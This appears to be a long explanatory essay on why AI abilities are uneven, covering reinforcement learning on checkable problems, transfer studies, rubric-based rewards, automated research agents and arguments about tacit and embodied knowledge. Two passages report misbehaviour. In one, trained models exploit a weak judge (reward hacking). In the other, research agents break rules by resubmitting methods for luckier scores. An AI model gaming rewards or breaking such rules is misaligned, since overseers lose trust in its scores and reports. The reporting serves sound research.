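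How long a newly discovered failure lasts is also evidence of whether the gaps are closing. The first ARC test was released in 2019, and models took more than six years to come close to full marks. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score on the foundation's standard comparison rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. If critics search equally hard each year and the failures they find last for less and less time, failures are probably becoming harder to find. But developers also respond faster to a widely watched test, and taste and judgment have no comparable test.

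## Would self-improvement fill in the weak areas?

People use "self-improvement" for three processes. A model can practise on problems with checkable answers and learn from its own attempts. AI systems can search for better training methods, which developers then apply to other models. AI systems can also do the research that produces their successors, including deciding what those successors most need to learn. People usually choose the goal in the first two processes. AI systems would repair a weakness that no person had noticed only if they also chose the goals.

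### How a model learns from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the main form of practice. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, describe a common version called GRPO, which repeats these steps:

1. The developer's software picks a problem with a known answer, such as a contest mathematics question.
2. The model writes several solutions, which differ because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities.
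3. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. The program calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
5. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable, with a limit on the size of each change.

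If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Practice therefore works only on problems that the model sometimes but not always solves. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, the chance of a success in eight attempts is less than 0.1%.

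Researchers disagree about how much new ability self-improvement adds. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites evidence from 2025 that practice can help a model succeed in fewer attempts while narrowing the range of problems it can solve at all. But it also cites a study in which prolonged training made rare successful solutions more likely.

### Karpathy's argument from verifiability

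In *Verifiability* (quoted in Willison, 2025), Karpathy argues that AI progresses fastest on tasks a model can practise. The model must be able to start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each one. Writing a program to pass a set of tests meets all three conditions. A wedding speech happens only once, and no software can measure how well it went, so it meets none of them. Karpathy writes that for tasks like this, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills carry over from other tasks. He thinks this difference between tasks makes the frontier of AI abilities jagged.

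Measurements of progress partly fit his account. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) examined four measures and found that progress had sped up on three: Epoch's Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. All three draw heavily on programming or mathematics. On these measures, models trained to reason at length improved two to three times as fast as other models.

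The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, so software can check these results too. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories have not focused their training on this kind of task. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

If that explanation is right, models improve at a task only if it is checkable and a laboratory chooses to train on it. According to Dubach, Karpathy similarly argued in his 2026 talk that capability follows whatever laboratories put into training, and that verifiability mainly determines the order in which AI automates tasks. In that case the weak areas would improve last, and how long they stay weak would depend partly on what laboratories consider worth the money.

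### Does practice on checkable problems transfer?

Practice could fill in weak areas it doesn't target if the skills it builds carry over to them. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems. Some copies learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, while another practised with a reward for correct answers. Of the imitating copies, the table shows the one trained on the longer, step-by-step solutions. Scores are percentages.

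| Test | Before | After imitation | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Practice on mathematics alone raised every score, though only slightly for following instructions. Imitation raised the mathematics and science scores almost as much but lowered the other three. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared more than 20 existing models. Some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format, since a model that scores 10% on simple questions about a passage is probably getting the format wrong. These tests have answers that software can check, so they don't show what happens to abilities that are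 hard to score.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, included open-ended conversation. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. In some runs, a program checked the final answer. In others, a reward model scored the whole response without seeing a correct answer. A reward model is a separate network trained on people's preferences between responses.

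| Prompts and reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with an answer checker improved conversation considerably, but it raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only about half as much as training on conversation did. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable problems, from a wide range of subjects, scored 30.3, still below the model trained on conversation. The starting model had received no post-training, so part of its early improvement in conversation may just have come from learning to answer a user.

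Transfer in the other direction was stronger. The model trained on conversation came close to the one trained with the checker on most tests of mathematics and programming, although its reward never depended on a reference answer. It scored lower on the hardest contest problems, AIME (11.7% vs. 14.3%), and on MBPP, a second programming test (56.4% vs. 61.1%). Most of the gains in reasoning in this experiment therefore did not require an exact checker. Yin and colleagues also found no narrowing. On 90 AIME problems, the trained models they examined beat the original at every number of attempts up to 32.

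The conversation scores come from another language model, which may share the reward model's biases. Adjusting Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting still left a 14-point gap between training on conversation and training on mathematics with the checker, so those two features do not explain the gap. It is unclear whether the pattern would hold in models many times larger.

Transfer is uneven even between checkable subjects. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with small models, training on questions about tables raised accuracy on simulation tasks by 14.6 percentage points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised it by only 5.0. Mathematics was among the subjects that transferred least. By contrast, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that mathematics transferred best, with a gain of 25.9 points in general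 reasoning, and that writing database queries was the most isolated skill. However, that study compares guaranteed minimum accuracies, not the scores themselves. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* attributes many such conflicts to how well the starting model already suits the target task. A developer therefore can't assume that training on mathematics will repair a particular weakness.

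### Rewards for work without a single right answer

Instead of relying on transfer, developers can try to build a reward for the weak area itself. One method is to write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and have a language model check each response against it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward in one version as:

reward = total weight of the items satisfied / total weight of all items

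Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives a weight of 1.0 to advising emergency care, 0.7 to listing the warning signs and 0.3 to asking about family history. An answer that satisfies the first and last items earns 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65.

Another version, in which the judge reads the rubric and gives one overall score, worked best. Gunjal and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested the model on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations. The model scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% after training with a judge that had no rubric. When another AI system wrote the rubrics without seeing a reference answer, the score was 32.0%. The method therefore worked better with reference answers, which may not be available in the areas where models are weakest.

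In these experiments GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, provided the rewards during training and also judged the final answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same company, Scale AI, found that GPT-4o-mini is a weak judge. In that study, models were trained with its rewards while three stronger models checked its decisions. Early in the medical training, all three rejected 39% of the rubric items for which GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to give credit. By the end, all three rejected 65%. The model in training was increasingly learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, a form of reward hacking, in which the reward rises without a matching improvement in the work.

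General leniency in the judge would not explain why the two judges' scores moved apart during training because, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores equally. In training with the weak judge, HealthBench scores also peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of their gain.

A stronger judge made fewer such mistakes, but the rubric remained a problem. When the three strong models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving things out. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this imbalance a plausible cause but did not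 test it by changing the weights. All the judges were language models, and each condition had only one training run.

The 182-page economics paper that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote for Mollick had a similar fault, though it is unknown whether rubric rewards contributed to it. For creative writing, *Writing-Zero* (2025) uses a judge model to compare pairs of drafts according to principles of good writing, rather than a fixed checklist, and reports stable training. This may suit matters of taste better, but the result still depends on the judge model's preferences. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have a "universal verifier" that would make this kind of training work in every field. Nothing concrete had appeared by the time of GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*.

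### Could automated researchers repair the gaps?

Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they also describe the opposing view, that a sufficiently advanced AI system might direct its own learning and remove any relative weakness. The system would have to find the weakness, devise a way to measure it, obtain suitable data or invent a training method, and check that the fix had not damaged anything else. It could then repeat the process on the next weakness without waiting for a laboratory to take an interest.

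Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the later steps of this process in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including agreeing with a user's false belief, making claims that a source does not support, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a single processor and shared their results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

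The agents' score on each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement they achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect 1. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is 0. The geometric mean, which is the p = 0 case of Fourati's family of averages, therefore gives the agents a strong reason to work on whichever benchmark is furthest behind.

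For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The human ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents did better on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing results, while the humans could not. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. Giving new agents a human idea to start from did not help, which suggests that the agents needed little guidance on methods once people had supplied the goal.

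In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. This is closer to AI systems improving their successors, but people again chose the goal, and Anthropic was studying its own models.

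The experiments did not include a search for unknown weaknesses. People picked the ten behaviours and validated the benchmarks. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the goal had to be fairly broad. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure. Mollick, for example, complained that a website was a "slog", and that weakness would need a test before agents could work on it.

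Repairing bad behaviour may also be easier than adding a missing ability. A model that agrees with a user's false claim may already know the truth, so training only has to make it act on that knowledge. The agents checked for side effects only in mathematics, academic knowledge and following instructions. A method that made the model worse at humour or at reading clocks would have passed this check, and could have left the model's abilities more uneven.

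Agents sometimes cheated even when the goal was well defined. Chen and colleagues found that agents broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. A goal that is harder to measure would give an agent more ways to raise its score without fixing the weakness.

### Slow feedback and the bottleneck

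Trying 150 methods at 30 minutes each takes 75 hours of processor time. If each result took a month, 150 trials would take 12.5 years one after another, or 2.5 years with five running at once. A medical treatment, a teaching method or a business plan can take a month or more to show whether it works. Robots learning from their own trials have to wait for each movement to finish. More computing power does not make a patient recover faster, though better simulations or forecasts could reduce the number of real trials. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which experiments are worth running.

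AI research itself consists largely of code and experiments on computers, so self-improvement is likely to benefit coding and research first. The overall effect depends on the parts that do not speed up. If AI makes a share p of a process s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 80% of it ten times faster. The project now takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could be at most 5 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

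The formula also shows why AI developers might want to repair some weak areas. Making the same 80% of the work a hundred times faster, instead of ten, raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8. Extending the tenfold gain to 90% of the work raises it to 5.3. Once AI is fast at most of a process, extending it to the remaining tasks can speed up the whole process more than making it even faster at the tasks it already does well. Morris and colleagues make the related point that AI coding ability speeds up research only if coding is the bottleneck. But this incentive applies only to weaknesses that slow AI research, and an AI laboratory could automate nearly all of its work with a model that can't read an analog clock.

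Faster research shortens the lag between strong and weak areas reaching the same level only if it also speeds up progress in the weak areas. For example, METR estimated that computer use lags two years behind software. That lag would shrink to about seven months if progress in both became 3.6 times faster, but it would grow if only software sped up.

### How much AI research do AI systems do?

Most figures on how much AI contributes to AI research come from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, describes how Claude has taken over much of the company's programming. Press headlines differ on its share of the code. The Next Web's was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and The Decoder's was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Neither figure is an estimate of p in the formula for the overall speed-up, because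 p is a share of research time, not of code. Someone still has to decide what to build and check the result. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law would predict.

The essay also cites a public benchmark in which an AI system receives a published paper's code and data and tries to reproduce the results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. This is a large gain in a real part of research, but the correct results are known in advance, so the benchmark does not test whether a system can choose a question worth studying.

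According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI makes research far more efficient while people continue to direct it, or AI systems improve themselves without human direction. The company places itself on the second path, which would mean that people there still decide what the next model should be good at.

If AI systems were already speeding up their own development, progress should keep accelerating. In its study of the four measures, Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to earlier results and compared how well they predicted later ones. Across the three measures that had sped up, two straight lines described the results best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving faster. This suggests a change in 2024, when developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason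 for longer. That change could have happened without AI systems doing the research. On individual measures, however, some curves that keep getting steeper predicted the results nearly as well. The study dates from April 2026, so it cannot rule out a more recent effect of automated research.

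## Why think that text leaves out tacit knowledge?

Faster AI research would not give a text-only model knowledge that people never put into text. Arguments that such knowledge exists usually start with the work of Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that he knew how to ride a bicycle but could not tell how he kept his balance. He later wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", a sentence that *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* traces to his book *The Tacit Dimension*.

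Polanyi argued that people can describe what they attend to, but are uncertain or ignorant about the things they only rely on while attending to something else. A cyclist, for example, watches the road while relying on sensations from the hands, hips and inner ear.

A physicist can state part of what the cyclist cannot. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi gave the rule that a rider who starts to fall must steer into a curve, which has to be sharper at low speed. In modern notation:

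1/r = g · tan θ / v²

Here r is the radius of the curve, θ the angle of lean, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. A rider leaning 5 degrees at 4 metres a second needs a curve with a radius of about 19 metres, or under 5 metres at half that speed. Learning the formula does not teach anyone to ride. "Cannot tell" can mean that nobody can state the rule, or that stating it does not pass on the skill. Only the first implies that something is missing from text.

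In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He rejected the idea that a skilled person first consults a rule and then applies it. People can apply a rule well or badly, so applying it well would require another rule, and so on without end. One of his examples was a witty person who makes good jokes but cannot give a recipe for them. This example doesn't obviously count against language models, because jokes are made of words, and a network can also learn to produce them without storing a recipe.

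### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins complains that Polanyi made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is" (quoted in Kiesling, *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*). In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective types.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort, but that they may keep secret, think too obvious to mention, or never have had a reason to write down. Toner's colleague who manages grants, for example, could probably list the guidance documents that are out of date. People could write all of this down, so a model lacks it only until someone does and a developer includes it in the training data.

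Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people have but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Text can include the steering formula and advice to look ahead, but reading them does not train a rider's reflexes. Collins attributes this to human limits. He thinks a rider could balance by following written instructions on a small asteroid, where a bicycle would fall very slowly. On Earth the brain is too slow to do that, but a computer may not be. So the fact that people can't learn to ride from written instructions doesn't show that a machine couldn't use them. A text-only model, however, has no sensors to measure the bicycle's lean and no way to steer.

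Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Examples include the rules for using language and, for cyclists in traffic, knowing what drivers expect of them. Collins considered this the hardest kind for machines to acquire, because people learn it by taking part in social life. But when the practice itself consists of writing, text records much of it. Training text can include millions of examples of how people soften a refusal or address a judge. It contains much less evidence about what a driver's glance means at a junction, and a model may not reflect conventions that change after its training data end.

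### The argument in steps

The argument that text-only models must lack tacit competence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some competence rests on knowledge that people do not state.
2. What people do not state is absent from text.
3. A model learns only what its training data contain.
4. Therefore, a text-only model lacks that competence.

Cycling and joke-telling support the first premise, but grammar is a counterexample to the claim that unstated knowledge is absent from text. English speakers write "a big red ball" and hardly ever "a red big ball". Few could state the rule that size comes before colour, but it can still be inferred from their sentences. Suppose writers who follow the rule put size first 99% of the time, while writers with no preference do so half the time. Each phrase with size first is then 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 times as likely if writers follow the rule than if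 they have no preference. Ten independent phrases with size first multiply the odds in favour of the rule by 1.98¹⁰, or about 900.

Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little evidence to work out the rules of grammar, so they must be born with a universal grammar. The roboticist Brooks, in *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, thinks this theory needs more support to survive the success of language models. The models show that a large body of text contains enough evidence to learn to write grammatically, but not that children learn the same way. A child might hear 100 million words by age ten, whereas GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion, 5,000 times as many.

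The argument seems sound partly because "contain" has two meanings. If text contains only what it states, unstated knowledge is absent, but models plainly learn more than their data state. If text also contains whatever a reader could infer from it, models may learn only what their data contain, but unstated knowledge is often present. Neither meaning makes both premises true. To repair the argument, someone would have to identify a competence that depends on knowledge that people do not state and that leaves no usable trace in their writing.

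### From written rules to examples

Economists encountered Polanyi's idea as a limit on automation. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, coined the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the fact that people's tacit knowledge of the world often exceeds their explicit understanding. Bookkeeping is easier to automate than housework because a programmer has to write out every step, and clerks can state the rules they follow. The share of US private non-residential investment going to computers, other information-processing equipment and software rose from about 8% in 1950 to more than 30% in 2012, but Autor warned against inferring from this growth that computers suited every task.

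A program that learns from examples doesn't need a stated rule. Nobody can write a complete definition that lets a program recognise chairs in photographs, but a program can infer a rule from thousands of photographs that people have labelled. Autor described this as inferring rules that people apply tacitly without understanding them explicitly. He still thought the obstacles to automating work that required adaptability, common sense and creativity were immense. But developers now needed enough examples of workers using a skill, rather than an explanation of it.

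Text contains examples of some skills but only descriptions of others. A translated letter or a mathematical proof is the work itself, so a model trained on it learns from an example of the skill. A cyclist's diary describes the ride and leaves out whatever the cyclist did not notice. If Polanyi is right about attention, that includes many of the sensations that balance depends on. His idea therefore supports the argument best for physical skills, and even then only for details that writers neither mention nor reveal through the results they describe.

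A stronger claim is that some knowledge is ineffable, meaning that no words could convey it. Trott argues in *Language models and the ineffable* that nobody could test whether a text-only model lacks such knowledge, because the question and the answer would both have to be in words. Some system trained on words could then in principle give the right answer, even if it only looked the answer up in an enormous table. Trott recommends testing models on altered versions of a task, but does not think this removes the uncertainty about how they solve it.

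Even if a right answer can be put into words, a model may not be able to learn it from the available text. The combination of a safe is easy to write down, but if its owner has never let any hint of it into print, no amount of reading will reveal it. Trott's argument therefore counts against claims that text could never convey knowledge that a written test can measure, but it doesn't settle whether existing text conveys that knowledge.

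What people can put into words also depends on their language. Trott reports that English speakers name colours and shapes more consistently than smells, while speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers, name smells as consistently as colours and shapes. Some of what English text omits therefore reflects English vocabulary. Pain is harder to describe, but patients can still give useful information about it by choosing among words on the McGill Pain Questionnaire, such as "throbbing", "pulsing" and "beating", which all suggest a rhythm. A doctor can learn something about the pain from these words without knowing how it feels.

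### The octopus argument

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a separate argument in *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020) about whether anyone could learn what words mean from words alone. *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018. Bender and Koller define form as the marks or sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between form and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. If we write this relation as a set of pairs (expression, intention), text gives a model only the expressions.

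In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen anything on the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk, and when she sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply with the kind of praise that followed earlier inventions. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it can't give useful advice because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

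The octopus fails because it lacks grounding, a connection between the words and the things they stand for. This failure does not depend on tacit knowledge, since the islander states in full how to build the catapult. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, Trott compares the general problem of grounding to learning a foreign language from a dictionary written only in that language, where every definition leads to more unfamiliar words.

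Critics can answer that the octopus has read too little. It overhears only two people, while a language model trains on a vast range of writing that includes advice about bears. Chat assistants now answer such questions sensibly, although most have also trained on images. Bender and Koller could reply that a text-only model would still mean nothing by "bear", however good its advice. On that version of the argument, a model could lack meaning without ever failing in a way that a written conversation would reveal.

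Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, which text can show. Similarly, someone with a list of the distances between towns can draw an accurate map, but can't tell which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image. Once they know the true positions of three towns that are not in a straight line, they can work out the rest. If language works similarly, text supplies most of the structure, and a little sensory data could connect it to the world. Bender and Koller would still be right about text alone, but their conclusion would matter much less for multimodal models.

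It is also unclear how much human understanding depends on the senses. After reading that someone hammered a nail into a wall, people recognise a picture of a horizontal nail faster than a picture of a vertical one. Trott takes results like this as good evidence that readers simulate what they read, but the simulation may be a by-product of understanding. The evidence that understanding requires simulation is weaker. In one experiment on people with brain damage, those with motor deficits were worse at recognising action verbs, and those with visual deficits were worse at recognising nouns for visible things. But the participants only had to decide whether a string of letters was a word, which takes much less than understanding a sentence.

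### Browning and LeCun's case

Browning and LeCun, in *AI and the limits of language*, argue that language is only one way of representing knowledge. A musical score, a recording and a musician's ability to play the piece preserve different information. Language works well for describing separate objects and abstract relations, but poorly for irregular shapes, brushwork and a surfer's movements. Pictures have different weaknesses. For example, it is hard to draw "either Picasso or Twombly".

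Browning and LeCun also argue that readers get little from a sentence unless they already understand the situation it describes. In "The box was in the pen", "pen" could mean a playpen or a writing instrument, and readers use their knowledge of the sizes of boxes and pens to tell which. They cite research on children's reading in which background knowledge mattered more than general comprehension strategies. In their view, people bring a non-linguistic understanding of the world to every text, while a language model can draw only on other text.

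They accept that predicting words teaches a model real skills, such as explaining jokes, and that the network stores these as know-how rather than as a database of sentences. But they call its understanding shallow, like that of a student who has learned a subject's jargon but can't do the practical work.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote in 2022 that models could explain long division but not perform it, and could remember only about a paragraph. Later models have overcome both weaknesses, though most of them are multimodal, so their success does not test the claim about language alone. But the earlier failures did not support that claim either, because every step of long division can be written down. Surfing is a better example, though it does not show how much a model can learn about waves and boards without being able to surf. Experiments on physical and sensory concepts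 can test that.

Low bandwidth is also not enough to support Browning and LeCun's claim that such a system will "never" approximate human intelligence, because a slow channel can carry any amount of information given enough time. Only Browning and LeCun's claim that language is the wrong kind of representation could justify "never", and that claim has to be consistent with the grammar example, in which text reveals knowledge that it does not state. The Hedgehog Review (2023) makes a similar claim, that language models cannot capture tacit, embodied or musical knowledge, "however large".

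### Comparing a child's vision with a model's text

LeCun has supported his view by comparing the volume of data that children and models receive. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reproduces an early version, which works out roughly as follows:

- text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes
- child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes a second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

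On these figures, a four-year-old has seen more than 50 times as much data as a large language model has read.

The difference is much smaller in LeCun's more recent version, mostly because he assumes that the eyes send data to the brain at a tenth of the earlier rate. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a Vietnamese news report, gives 20 trillion tokens at 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes (TB) of text. The child receives 2 megabytes (MB) a second, or about 115 TB over the same 16,000 hours. In July 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun put both at about 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 TB, and said a person would need 400,000 years to read that much text.

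That rate is very uncertain. Other estimates for the optic nerves range from about 1 to 10 megabits (1.25 MB) a second. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) estimates only 474 kilobits a second for the senses together, but suggests the true figure may be higher. The table applies each rate to 16,000 waking hours.

| Assumed rate | Data received by age four | Compared with 60 TB of text |
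|---|---|---|
| 20 MB/s (LeCun's earlier figure) | 1,150 TB | 19 times as much |
| 2 MB/s (LeCun's later figure) | 115 TB | 1.9 times as much |
| 1.25 MB/s (10 megabits) | 72 TB | 1.2 times as much |
| 0.06 MB/s (474 kilobits) | 3.4 TB | about one-eighteenth |

Even an exact count of bytes would not show how much a child or a model could learn. At 2 MB a second, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes but almost no information. In information theory, an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. If a model gives the next token a probability of 1/8, that token carries 3 bits, even though it takes up 24 bits of storage. Video usually carries even less information relative to its size, because most of each frame closely resembles the one before.

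LeCun replied, as Le records it, that a system learning by prediction needs redundancy. This is partly right, since such a system can learn only when one part of the data helps to predict another. It can learn nothing useful from random noise, even though noise contains many bits of information. But *On the efficiency of human intelligence* points out that training text is redundant too. The important difference is what the patterns are about. Video contains many examples of objects falling and colliding, while text contains many examples of legal reasoning and family arguments. We can't tell from the number of bytes which of these a learner could master.

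People blind from birth can develop ordinary intelligence and learn much about the visual world. In *Language and Experience* (1985), the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a child who lost her sight soon after birth. When they asked her to "look up", she raised her hands, while blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads. She also understood that sighted people could perceive things without touching them. Many blind adults know that red is more like orange than like blue, which they must have learned largely from what other people say. Human intelligence therefore does not require a large volume of visual data, and language can convey some visual facts. But blind people can still touch, hear and move, so their success does not show that text alone is enough.

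### LeCun's current position

LeCun now objects to how language models learn as well as to what they learn from. He has left Meta to found AMI Labs, for which he reportedly raised $1 billion. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he expects machines to eventually be as intelligent as humans in every domain, though he thinks this will take several conceptual breakthroughs.

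LeCun's main objection concerns prediction. A language model can assign a probability to every token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Developers can divide images into small squares and treat these as tokens, but LeCun says this doesn't work well. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll one metre to the left or one metre to the right. The single prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the midpoint, even though the ball won't end up there. A model trained to predict pixels in this way averages over thousands of uncertain details and produces a blur. LeCun wants models to ignore unpredictable details and predict a more abstract description of the scene. AMI Labs is developing this approach with video.

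He also wants a system to have a world model, which predicts how an action will change the world, so that it can search for actions that lead to a goal. Another complaint in LeCun and Manyika is that paying experts to answer every rare question would be far too expensive, so a model that seemed very clever can suddenly look stupid when asked one.

LeCun's current position is therefore broader than his 2022 claim about language alone. Adding pictures to a model's training data would not satisfy him if the model still learned by predicting tokens. Text might still contain enough evidence about the physical world, even if predicting tokens is a poor way to extract it. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, the cognitive scientist Tenenbaum (2026) takes a middle position, that language will be very useful when combined with probabilistic programs and Bayesian models of thought.

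LeCun cites as evidence what machines still cannot do. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he says that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart". In Seoul in October 2026, he noted that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, according to IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*. METR's finding that Tesla's system improved much more slowly than software models is consistent with this contrast. But the teenager's training also includes well over a decade of seeing and moving. And the lack of a fully self-driving car could be due to missing data, the wrong method of prediction, or the very high reliability that driving requires.

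## What can models learn about the physical world from text?

Text-only models can reproduce many human judgments about colours and musical notes, but they agree less well with people about how much a word has to do with seeing, smelling or moving. When a model fails a test of this kind, there are three possible explanations:

- The information is missing from text. No text-only model could then pass, so one that passes without having seen the answers rules this explanation out.
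- The information is in the text, but the model did not learn it. A larger model, or one that learns from the same text in a different way, should do better.
- The model learned the information but does not use it when asked. Rewording the question, giving a few examples or examining the network should bring it out.

Only the first would support the claim that text-only models must lack embodied knowledge.

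### How the tests work

One method is to have people and models rate the same words, for instance on how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Researchers then check whether the ratings agree, often with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + … + d_n²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of words, and each d is the difference between a word's rank in the two lists. If a model ranks five words as people do except that it swaps the top two, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.9. A high correlation shows that a model can predict what people report about their senses, but not that it has any sensations. If the human ratings are public, the model may have memorised them.

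Researchers can also examine the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a network uses to represent words. They fit a formula that predicts human ratings from the vectors of some words, then test it on other words. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) does this with a simple kind of vector that reflects only which words occur near each other, to avoid the influence of images and memorised answers. If the formula predicts the ratings of the other words accurately, the vectors contain information about those ratings, but the model may not use it.

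*The Grounding Gap* (2026) gives a possible example. When 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts, they consistently differed from people in how they related the concepts to experience. Yet the researchers found features related to the same dimensions of experience inside Google's Gemma models. The study is not a test of text-only training, because the 21 models included leading ones, most of which now train on images.

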